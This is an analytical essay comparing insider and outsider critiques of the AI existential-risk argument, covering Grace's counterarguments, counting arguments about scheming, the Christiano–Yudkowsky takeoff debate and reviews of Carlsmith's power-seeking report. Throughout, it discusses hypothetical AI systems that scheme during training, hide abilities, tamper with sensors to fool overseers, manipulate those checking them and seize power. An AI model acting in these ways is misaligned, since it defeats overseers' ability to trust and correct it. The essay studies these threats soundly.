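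The reply is correct, so outsiders should not be treated as a neutral jury. But critics do not have to be neutral to find errors, and two groups with different biases may miss different things. Suppose an early premise contains a fatal flaw that each insider has a 2 percent chance of finding and each outsider a 20 percent chance. If they all work independently, ten insiders would have about an 18 percent chance of finding it, while five insiders and five outsiders would have about a 70 percent chance. If the flaw were in a late premise and the odds were reversed, replacing half of the insiders with outsiders would lower the chance from about 89 percent to 70. On these invented figures, adding outsiders improves the chance of finding an early error by much more than it reduces the chance of finding a late one.

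Bringing in outsiders doesn't help if they share the assumption in question. De Cruz describes a complaint of this kind about philosophy of religion, where most of the debate is between Christian theists and scientific naturalists, and neither group pays much attention to views such as pantheism and deism. Adding more atheists would have made the debate more balanced, but they would probably have kept arguing about the Christian God.

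## Lists of counterarguments written by people in the field

If Trammell's filter works as he describes, insiders' objections should mostly concern the later steps of the AI risk argument, because people who reject an early step tend to leave. Katja Grace's 2022 list is the best place to check. It has sixteen objections: two to the claim that superhuman systems will be goal-directed, four to the claim that their goals will be bad, nine to the claim that they will overpower humanity, and one to the whole argument. For each, Grace describes how the world might look if the objection were right, so her list is easier to test against events than most writing on the subject.

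Jenner and Treutlein wrote the most detailed reply, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). They think that without big advances in alignment, continued AI development would probably end in catastrophe.

### Systems with weak goals

Grace thinks "goal-directed" can mean two different things. A utility maximiser always does whatever most increases some quantity, given its beliefs, so it has a reason to seize anything that might help. But no physical machine can do the full calculation. She calls real systems pseudo-agents, and they lie on a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and, near the other, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

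A household robot built from a huge number of reflexes ("if in the hallway, move north") might tidy reliably without looking for strange new ways to tidy. If strong maximisers tend to cause damage, buyers have a reason to prefer weaker systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules.

She also objects that nobody has measured how strong the pressures towards goal-directedness are, or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require. Even a system that tries to become more consistent may fail. In her example, a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that its ranking of oranges and pears is unstable and sets them equal, but its preferences still run in a circle.

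In reply to Grace, Jenner and Treutlein call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some outcome, whatever happens inside it. They agree with Grace that a system could drive a car from one place to another safely. But a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently cannot must use methods that people have not found, and Jenner and Treutlein expect most such methods to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect people to want outcomes of this kind, such as preventing all disease. Competition creates others, such as winning an election when the opponent also has a powerful AI.

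This is a good answer to the example of the robot made of reflexes, because such a robot would never cure a disease that nobody understands. It is less convincing against Grace's economic point, because buyers might not go as far as buying the systems that cause trouble. Jenner and Treutlein accept that people will mostly avoid building systems they know to be harmful. Their case depends on trial and error failing without enough warning, an engineering claim that neither side has established.

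One of Grace's scenarios has become less plausible. She imagined an economy where most demand was for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which transform an input without pursuing goals in the world. Developers have since built many agents, though these may still be far from utility maximisers.

### Goals that are nearly right

Grace's second group of objections concerns how far an AI's goals would be from ours. People's values differ from each other, so some difference may be harmless. Training may also produce only small differences. And many systems may care only about the near future, like a chess player who wants to win the current timed game and so has no reason to save up for better training. Jenner and Treutlein reply to this last point that a goal spanning a few years is long enough, since they think an AI able to take over the world would need less than a year to do so.

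The most interesting objection in the group compares human values to faces. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile because leaving out one component, such as boredom, might make the ideal future a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace points out that faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, but a system that learns from a lot of data makes other kinds of mistakes.

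Jenner and Treutlein accept that errors in an AI's values do limited harm if they are small everywhere. Let U(s) be how good a state of the world s really is, and V(s) how good the AI rates it. If the two never differ by more than ε, the state the AI rates highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the AI can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best state by at most ε. But V might match U almost perfectly wherever people can check and be very wrong elsewhere. In their example, an AI tampers with the sensors so that all looks well to its overseers, and training on human approval would reward it for that.

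Nate Soares made a similar point in a tweet, asking someone to wake him "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". An image generator produces typical faces, but a system that searched for the image that scored highest on a face detector would probably find something that isn't a face. Another commenter objected that nobody uses image generators that way, and that the most typical face from such a model looks ordinary.

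The sensor example is probably the best of the replies to Grace's list. But it matters most if powerful systems search hard for extreme outcomes, which Grace disputes in her objections about goal-directedness.

### Whether the systems would prevail

Grace argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. A system somewhat cleverer than any human would therefore add to this shared knowledge, probably for its owner's profit, but would not outmatch civilisation. Grace partly withdraws this argument, because her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating.

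The other objections in this group are shorter. People with good AI tools might nearly keep up with independent AI agents. Employers may avoid machines they cannot trust. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, leave little room for improvement above human level, though she guesses that there is plenty of room overall. Money, allies and legal rights may matter as much as intelligence, and she notes as an example that Mensa is not a major force in the world. Nobody has established how much AI labour there will be, how much of it would go into seizing power, or how fast systems would improve themselves. The terms "control" and "power" are also vague.

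Grace also doubts that most goals make a takeover worthwhile. She gives herself as an example: she would like some good romance, but conquering the universe would be a very inefficient way to get it. She accepts that a takeover would be easier for an advanced AI than for her, but argues that someone has to show it would be easy enough to become the obvious plan.

Jenner and Treutlein drop Grace's definition of superhuman systems as somewhat more capable than the best human. They argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some could overpower humanity, but they don't answer the nine objections one by one.

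One reader replied that this threshold moves, because people will get better at controlling AI and can use some systems to keep others in check. The Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, and weapons have improved enormously since, but no single soldier today can take over even a small city. Coups need many plotters, who have trouble trusting one another. These objections were stronger than the reply to them, and one of the two authors agreed that their response "doesn't address this well." That author offered other worries, including that people might own the whole economy on paper while finding it harder and harder to get what they want.

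### Corporations, and what Grace still believes

Grace's last objection replaces "AI systems" in the argument with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from most people's, and they do things that no individual could. By the same reasoning they should have destroyed us, but so far they have caused problems that people can mostly contain. Jenner and Treutlein answer that a corporation consists of relatively few people who coordinate imperfectly, so it cannot grow in ability as AI systems might. Grace had anticipated such answers, and says that if this difference is what makes AI dangerous, the argument needs to mention it. Jenner and Treutlein's answer saves the conclusion by adding a premise about how far AI abilities can grow.

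After listing sixteen objections, she still thinks enough of the uncertainties could turn out badly to justify concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely. In a talk the next year, *Will AI end everything?* (2023), she estimated the probability herself and called the topic crucially important. One reader of the list, who put the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent, suggested asking what obstacles each of her hopeful scenarios faced, and thought this might make people more worried.

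### Insiders who speak for the sceptics

Garfinkel had raised some of the same doubts in his 2018 talk. In the standard story, a single AI suddenly leaps ahead of everything else, receives a simple goal such as making paperclips, and pursues it with disastrous results. He doubted that one AI would pull ahead so suddenly. He also noted that machine-learning researchers usually work in the opposite order, choosing the goal or feedback first and then making the system capable. Machines already learn things that nobody can specify precisely, such as how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter, so human preferences may not be uniquely hard to learn. More generally, he disliked how much of the case depended on toy examples and fuzzy concepts like "optimization power".

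A separate objection, about how effective altruists should spend their money, was that a technology can change the world without giving anyone much influence over how it does so. For example, an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could have done almost nothing that would foreseeably affect the world today.

Garfinkel gave the talk partly because he knew of so little sceptical writing to recommend. He was therefore an insider standing in for absent outsiders, and he considered himself "not extremely well placed to give" the talk because he was not a technical researcher.

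Garfinkel was also selective about which doubts he passed on. Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Garfinkel rejected the comparison because nobody could be confident that advanced AI was so far away. Progress since then has supported him. He ended by ranking AI safety and governance well above most areas his audience might work in, and in 2020 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported that he still favoured expanding the field.

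In his 2019 list, Krueger tried to explain why machine-learning researchers did not engage with concerns about AI risk. A busy researcher might cite the poor record of doomsayers and the link to science fiction, or object that only non-experts are worried and that nobody can describe how the disaster would happen. The researcher might also find the idea unfalsifiable and too extreme, or think that their own systems are "dumb as doorknobs" and anything smarter is too far off to prepare for. Krueger had once felt something similar. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), he recalled that before the deep-learning revolution of 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime.

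Readers disagreed about whether Krueger had been fair. One, who claimed to be among the more senior researchers in AI safety, called some entries intentional straw men and said posts like this put them off the discussion. But a contributor to the *Alignment Newsletter* still found six of the eight entries compelling after learning the arguments.

In Krueger's list, a sceptic complains that belief in AI catastrophe is "purely a matter of faith". Another reader thought there was a better objection behind this complaint, that good work is much harder without quick feedback, which a project with only one chance cannot get. This objection had kept the reader out of the field for years. Krueger probably knew about the problem, but his summary of outsiders' views was weaker than the objection this reader had held as an outsider.

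### The dispute over counting arguments

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks a single argument at length. Belrose and Pope are partly insiders and partly outsiders, because they debate on the field's forums but first published the essay on a blog called AI Optimists. The argument comes from Joseph Carlsmith's report on scheming, where an AI behaves well during training while planning to pursue other goals later. According to the argument, a system needs fairly specific goals to perform well without scheming, whereas a schemer will perform well with almost any goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and training will probably produce one unless something prevents it.

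Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn. In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Each answer could be any of 19,999 sums, so there are 19,999^99,999,008 ways to answer the remaining problems, and nearly all of them get nearly every answer wrong. Yet trained networks do generalise to problems outside their training data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were near perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. These bad networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, so training must strongly favour the good ones.

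Some critics object to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided up. In May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrated this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if its midpoint is a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. A "random goal" is also undefined until someone describes the process that produces it.

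Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal stored apart from its habits of behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They think that if it searched much harder, it would propose cleaning the operating theatre forever instead of operating, but would not blackmail the hospital's managers. Soares would presumably agree that an extreme search gives absurd results, but he thinks such results are dangerous when they come from a powerful system. Belrose and Pope also reject the argument that schemers are more likely because they can have simpler goals, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

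The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the critique had counted the wrong things. It should have counted settings of a network's parameters, because training selects among these and many settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network has 100 on-off parameters, and that a rule for addition fixes 20 of them while memorising the training answers fixes 90. Then 2^80 settings implement the rule and only 2^10 memorise the answers, so a count of settings predicts that the network will learn the rule.

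In the comments on the essay, Steven Byrnes argued that a proper count still favours bad goals. A capable system that understands its training can score perfectly with any goal, so good performance does not show which goal it has. One reader had grudgingly given the essay +9 in a review, and cut the score to +1 after reading Byrnes's argument.

The same reader still thought training data could select the right goal from many. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a game-playing system learned to run right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. Byrnes thought such systems were far too simple to scheme. He accepted that counting arguments would be negligible evidence if scheming were not a realistic possibility for other reasons.

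Carlsmith had already called his looser version of the counting argument "not especially principled", but he defended it with an analogy. Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food, but a little knowledge of his tastes would soon outweigh the count. On this view, the title's "no evidence" is too strong, but a count cannot justify much confidence either, and the important question is which kinds of system are favoured by training.

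*SchemeArena* (2026) tests when AI agents scheme without being told to, by giving them tools, data and files and varying the conditions. It also tests what helps them succeed when they do get guidance, whether knowing they are monitored restrains them, and whether they act on scheming in their written reasoning. The five models tested include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a separate model, GPT-4o, simulates the tools' outputs.

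A test like this relies on observed behaviour under known conditions rather than an imagined space of goals, as Belrose and Pope wanted. Frequent unprompted scheming would make their 0.1 percent estimate hard to defend. Rare scheming would be less informative, because the tested models are much less capable than today's best, and the schemers that worry Byrnes would behave well if they recognised the test.

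### Where the objections fall

The table sorts the objections by the step they dispute. It omits Garfinkel's point about leverage because it concerns spending, and Krueger's list because he was reporting other people's reasons. It also omits narrower technical criticism, such as the alignment researcher Alexander Turner's doubts about theorems on power-seeking.

| | Superhuman AI is feasible | It will have goals | The goals will be bad | It will prevail | Whole argument |
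|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Garfinkel | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Belrose and Pope | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The totals rise towards the end of the argument, as the filter predicts, but this is weak evidence. Nine of the ten objections to the last step are Grace's, and without hers the bad-goals step has the most. She may also have found more to say about the last step because it makes more separate claims. And some of her nine concern ideas that newcomers meet early. For example, she disputes the idea that humans rule other species because they are more intelligent, which she says introductions to AI risk often begin with. A newcomer who rejected that idea might leave right away, even though Grace lists it under the last step.

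Jenner and Treutlein assume that people can build AI powerful enough to overpower humanity. They skip the question because Grace doesn't seem to dispute it, though they note that many sceptics would. Two of the eight reasons on Krueger's list, that today's systems are stupid and that smarter ones are too far off, concern this step or its timing. Grace may not raise the objection because people who doubt the assumption are less likely to join the field, but the assumption could also be correct.

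None of the writers in the table challenges the idea of a general scale of ability on which a machine can pass "the most capable human", although Grace notes that the room for improvement varies by task. Nor do they object to putting probabilities on events like these. The closest anyone came was in the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, where its author, pressed for odds on what a superintelligent AI would want, suggested that deep ignorance might not translate into a number at all, then conceded that being willing to take some bets and not others implied one.

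## Disputes between leading alignment researchers

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both think advanced AI could take control of the future away from people, but they disagree about how likely that is and how it would happen. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives many reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can do) to kill everyone. Christiano replied that year with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but made claims far stronger than his arguments could support.

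### Nineteen agreements

Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, which he thinks is much more likely than people destroying themselves with other technologies. He thinks such systems could arrive soon, before experts agree that they are dangerous, and he expects no strong technical barrier around human level. The catastrophe might be an abrupt coup. He expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, possibly months, once AI has a large impact. He also doubts that humanity would respond well, and COVID made him more doubtful.

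Some of the agreements are technical. Christiano thinks nobody could build a reward signal that he would be happy to let an arbitrarily clever AI maximise. He also thinks that sufficiently capable AIs with very different motives would all do well in training, because doing well would help them keep their influence.

The agreements therefore concern every step of Grace's outline, as well as the assumption that superhuman AI is feasible. The point about motives is close to the counting argument that Belrose and Pope attacked two years later. Because Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on this point, someone who followed only their dispute would not have learned that it was open to serious challenge.

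Two people can examine a premise separately and reach the same view, so their agreement does not prove that they neglected it. Some readers also questioned points the two men agreed on. Christiano had accepted that an AI is more likely to learn to predict whatever produces its training data than to learn a general habit of niceness. One commenter, who agreed with most of the post, would not accept this without knowing how the AI had been trained.

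Another commenter disputed Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knows how to make an AI care about things in the world rather than its own rewards and sensory data. The commenter argued that human genes already do something similar, since children reliably come to care about people and dogs. A reader replied that developers need to choose what an AI cares about, whereas nobody chose what humans care about. The commenter seemed to accept this distinction. Their exchange examined the second step of the AI risk argument, that the systems' goals will be bad, in more depth than anything in Christiano's list of agreements.

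### The main disagreements

Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the first "critical" try, when an AI is first capable enough to kill everyone if something goes wrong. Christiano agrees, but he thinks Yudkowsky often goes from this to claiming that nobody can learn from failures before then. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, for example, and study how a weak system might deceive its overseers. Christiano worries that companies can sell valuable AI without doing this work, so he considers the institutional problem harder and the scientific problem more ordinary. A commenter suggested that practice might prevent only the embarrassing failures and leave some surprises for the critical try. That depends on how well lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones, and Christiano wrote that people mostly didn't know.

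They also disagree about whether AI can help with alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. As Christiano reads him, Yudkowsky expects AI to improve itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions to other fields, including alignment. Christiano expects self-improvement to look like ordinary research, with AI systems suggesting ideas, finding faults in them and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time these systems can double the pace of AI research, they should be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

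Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs 12 more years and dangerous AI needs 10. If AI makes both fields of research five times faster, they will take 2.4 and 2 years, and alignment will still be late. If alignment needs only 8 years, it will be ready first at either pace. Equal acceleration does not change which comes first, so Christiano has a good answer to the claim that self-improvement makes disaster inevitable. But he has not shown that alignment will be ready in time, and he accepts that help from AI would not eliminate the problem. Faster research would also leave less time for things that AI cannot speed up as easily, such as passing laws.

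AI can help with alignment research only if people can tell its good work from its bad. Yudkowsky doubts they can, and expects an AI capable of such research to be good at manipulating whoever checks it. Christiano replies that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He also argues that developers will train AI mainly for research, so research skills may well come before a talent for manipulation. His general rule about checking is plausible, but in a footnote he mentions the possibility that an AI could tamper with sensors in ways people would not recognise even after examining its plans for a very long time.

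Christiano also disputes Yudkowsky's analogy between training and evolution. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely be both, at least within the present range of human behaviour. But the breeding analogy is reassuring only if developers can see which traits they are selecting, and Christiano had already agreed that AIs with very different motives might behave alike in training.

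### How abruptly AI takes off

Takeoff speed means how abruptly AI goes from having modest effects to being far more capable than people. In a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Scott Alexander, who explained the debate for general readers in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of about 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of around 19 percent a year, so Christiano expects a few years at about that rate before the first year at 100 percent.

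Alexander explains that in a gradual takeoff, governments would have time to react and researchers could test systems slightly below human level, but the outcome would depend on competition among many companies and states. In a sudden takeoff, he says, alignment methods would have to be ready before anyone could test them on a superhuman AI, and whoever built the first one would control the process.

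Christiano calls the gradual version "slow", but *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff need not take longer. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again six months later and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into one year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). Something would stop the process before then, but a "slow" takeoff could still end very quickly.

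Christiano mainly argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is still useful enough to change the economy. Yudkowsky answers that earlier versions may exist without having much effect. His example is a nuclear pile. If each neutron produces 0.999 successors on average, almost none are left after 10,000 generations, but if each produces 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing might wait quietly, while one that could hide everything would act.

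Yudkowsky's favourite example is chimpanzees, which have most of the same brain machinery as humans but far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies work directly on making their systems useful and so should find the easy improvements early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that forgot to have a sales department. Its sales would leap when it opened one, but few companies make that mistake.

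Alexander thought Christiano had shown that the chimpanzee example shouldn't count for much. That seems right, though discounting the example doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. The neutron example shows that a feedback loop can have a sharp threshold, but not that AI research has one. Academics outside AI safety have also studied whether it does.

World output may be a poor test of whether AI is improving smoothly. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone, partly because regulation and bureaucracy would keep useful AI out of the economy. If so, AI could improve smoothly for years and Christiano's prediction would still fail. Yudkowsky also thought a gradual takeoff would not save anyone. When he imagined one, he asked "how does this modify that we all die?" Christiano, according to Alexander, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three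 chance. Both men took it for granted that AI was extremely dangerous.

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the transcripts with little editing. In MIRI's summary, Christiano thought that systems like GPT-3 were already essentially AGI technology and only needed to be scaled up. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that it would probably take people by surprise. These views seem to predict different things, but the two had trouble finding a bet. Christiano imagined trillions of dollars going into AI research before the most dramatic changes. Yudkowsky said his model more or less ruled this out, and he hoped for a bet they could settle sooner.

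Christiano and Yudkowsky were still looking for evidence in their last conversation in the series. Yudkowsky considered one result very slight evidence for Christiano. He thought another, if true, flatly falsified Christiano's view of current AI. This was a report that a system called EfficientZero had learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. But Yudkowsky was having trouble working out how many frames its predecessor, MuZero, would have needed, and without that number it was hard to tell how large the improvement was.

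### The olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a question to bet on: whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Both thought this unlikely. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave it a probability of at least 16 percent. Christiano, who recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), settled on 8 percent. He gave 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

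Christiano had raised his estimate after seeing how much past contests varied. He thought an AI with four contests to try might well get one with enough easy problems, and this possibility made up most of his 8 percent estimate.

He also worked out what the result would mean. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold would double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, which Christiano called one bit of credit. An observer who had trusted them equally would then be about 67 percent confident that Yudkowsky was the better guide. If no AI won gold, the odds would shift towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, and the observer would be 52 percent confident that Christiano was the better guide.

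A commenter objected that 67 percent was far too large a change when neither man had thought much about the olympiad. Christiano largely agreed. He wrote that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little to do with whether progress is continuous in areas that attract heavy investment. Still, he said a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent.

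In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems. OpenAI's model scored 35 points out of 42, according to the announcement Willison reproduced on his blog. Yudkowsky had won, and a prediction market on the question resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation.

The year's problems were unusually uneven. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) cited a coach of the American team, who rated the difficulty of five problems between 5 and 25 and the last one at 50. The models solved the five, which were no harder than problems AI could already do, but neither solved the last. Epoch AI thought the main advance was in reliability, because the models had only one submission and made no logical errors. AI has since gone far beyond olympiad mathematics, but this gold medal was partly due to the kind of luck Christiano had described.

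After the result, one commenter on his post admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". The forecast was clear and the loser conceded, which is rare in arguments about AI risk. But the result had little bearing on their dispute about takeoff, and it provided no evidence on whether a capable AI would turn against people, because both men had already accepted that danger.

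### Hanson and the lone AI

Yudkowsky had already debated takeoff speed with Robin Hanson in 2008, on the blog they shared, and Alexander was among the thousands of readers. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as farming and industry did, with many people building on each other's inventions. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built something like a human mind, it could become vastly superhuman in anything from hours to a few years.

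Hanson knew the argument well and rejected its central premise, that one AI could improve so quickly that it outgrew everyone else's. He has since objected that an AI's superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth, because it was not yet superintelligent then. Defenders of the premise answer that developers often don't know what their models can do, even after training them.

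Christiano made a similar objection in 2022. Yudkowsky often imagines AI systems hiding their abilities until they are ready to act, but Christiano thinks training would select against systems that failed to do impressive things. Christiano had adopted much of Hanson's case for gradual change, and Yudkowsky grouped the two together, complaining that Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" could have come from the same "hostile universe" as Hanson's side of the debate.

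Hanson challenges premises that Christiano does not. He compares controlling AI to controlling large organisations, which people manage with some difficulty, and thinks that planning far ahead for it is like planning in 1500 how to control twentieth-century companies. These comparisons cast doubt on the assumption that AI is a new kind of danger, an assumption Christiano concedes in the first item on his list. Hanson also asks why anyone should trust a chain of reasoning about an unprecedented machine over the long record of economic change. Christiano uses economic trends too, but to argue about how the danger will arrive.

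Hanson expected copies of human brains running on computers to transform the economy, and he did not question whether machines could match or surpass people. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, and Alexander thinks this probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. Yudkowsky goes further, saying that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 refuted Hanson's expectations of specialised systems and smooth progress.

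These are serious failures for a forecaster, but they don't settle whether one AI could get far ahead of all the others. At the 2025 olympiad, models from two rival companies solved the same five problems, which looks more like the competition among many projects that Hanson describes than one project taking a large lead. The comparison is limited because neither model was rapidly redesigning itself.

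### What a bystander can learn

Christiano knew the technical work well enough to identify which of Yudkowsky's claims went beyond the arguments for them. He also cited a report by his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, which discussed at least ten difficulties that were as severe as Yudkowsky's technical ones. About half of them were not on Yudkowsky's list. Few outsiders could have done this, and insiders who later reviewed Yudkowsky's book have the same advantage.

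Christiano's reply also drew out disagreement that others had kept private. One commenter had privately listed objections to "AGI Ruin" when it appeared, and later found that many matched Christiano's. That overlap is better evidence than agreement from someone who had read Christiano first. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and wondered whether people were waiting for Christiano to disagree before they did. If they were, outsiders would have underestimated how much insiders disagreed with Yudkowsky.

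A bystander still has to decide how much to trust the premises that both men accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one insider puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if those premises are true, and another puts it at 90 percent. A bystander who gives the premises a 40 percent chance of being true, and sees no danger otherwise, should put the chance of catastrophe between 8 and 36 percent. If the insiders settled their dispute, the bystander would know which end of that range to favour but would have no new reason to change the 40 percent estimate.

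## One risk report reviewed by insiders and outsiders

Insiders and outsiders seldom judge the same premises, so it is hard to tell where they disagree. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from reviews of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which divides an argument for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability. Insiders, academic philosophers and superforecasters then gave their own probabilities for the same premises.

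The report is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly well what they would gain from power over people. The premises are claims about what will happen by 2070, and each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
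|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Safe systems will be much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Large failures | Some systems in use will seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
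| Disempowerment | The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power will ruin humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. Carlsmith was unsure of this figure. His low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

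### What the reviewers doubted

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked a range of people to review a draft of his report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) contains twelve of the reviews, including two he added in later years, and the results of a 2023 survey of 21 superforecasters. The figures below are percentages. Nate Soares skipped the incentives premise and gave one combined figure for the last three premises.

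| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Large failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insiders** | | | | | | | |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
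| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 (last three) | – | – | over 77 |
| **Philosophers** | | | | | | | |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| **Anonymous** | | | | | | | |
| Engineer on an AI research team | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Academic computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | under 1 | under 0.1 | under 0.001 |
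| **Superforecasters (median)** | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

As a group, the insiders did not strongly doubt any premise. Their lowest median was 64 percent, for disempowerment, and their medians for timelines and large failures were only a point higher. But individual insiders disagreed widely. Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo expected advanced AI soon and thought society would respond badly to warnings. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected it later, and thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He added that any systems they failed to correct might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones. Ben Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to select systems that do not seek power. Neel Nanda objected that the report treated decisions to deploy AI as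 rational calculations and paid too little attention to people's biases.

The philosophers were most doubtful that alignment would be difficult, and their median probability for it was 40 percent. David Thorstad, who has since published papers on the subject, gave it 0.1 percent because he wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all. He also doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. David Wallace suspected that nobody could build such systems without coming to understand their goals, and doubted that developers would teach goals through anything as crude as training data. He gave the report's timeline only a 10 percent probability, which now looks far too low. Christian Tarsney was somewhat more hopeful that people would avoid large failures. Ben Levinstein wanted more discussion of how well-behaved AIs might keep others in check, and of people voluntarily handing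 over power.

Both anonymous reviewers were confident that such systems would be feasible. The engineer expected early accidents to prompt corrections before any large failure. The computer scientist thought the report neglected the links between misaligned AI and deliberate misuse. This reviewer was also very doubtful about disempowerment, but may have misread the catastrophe premise.

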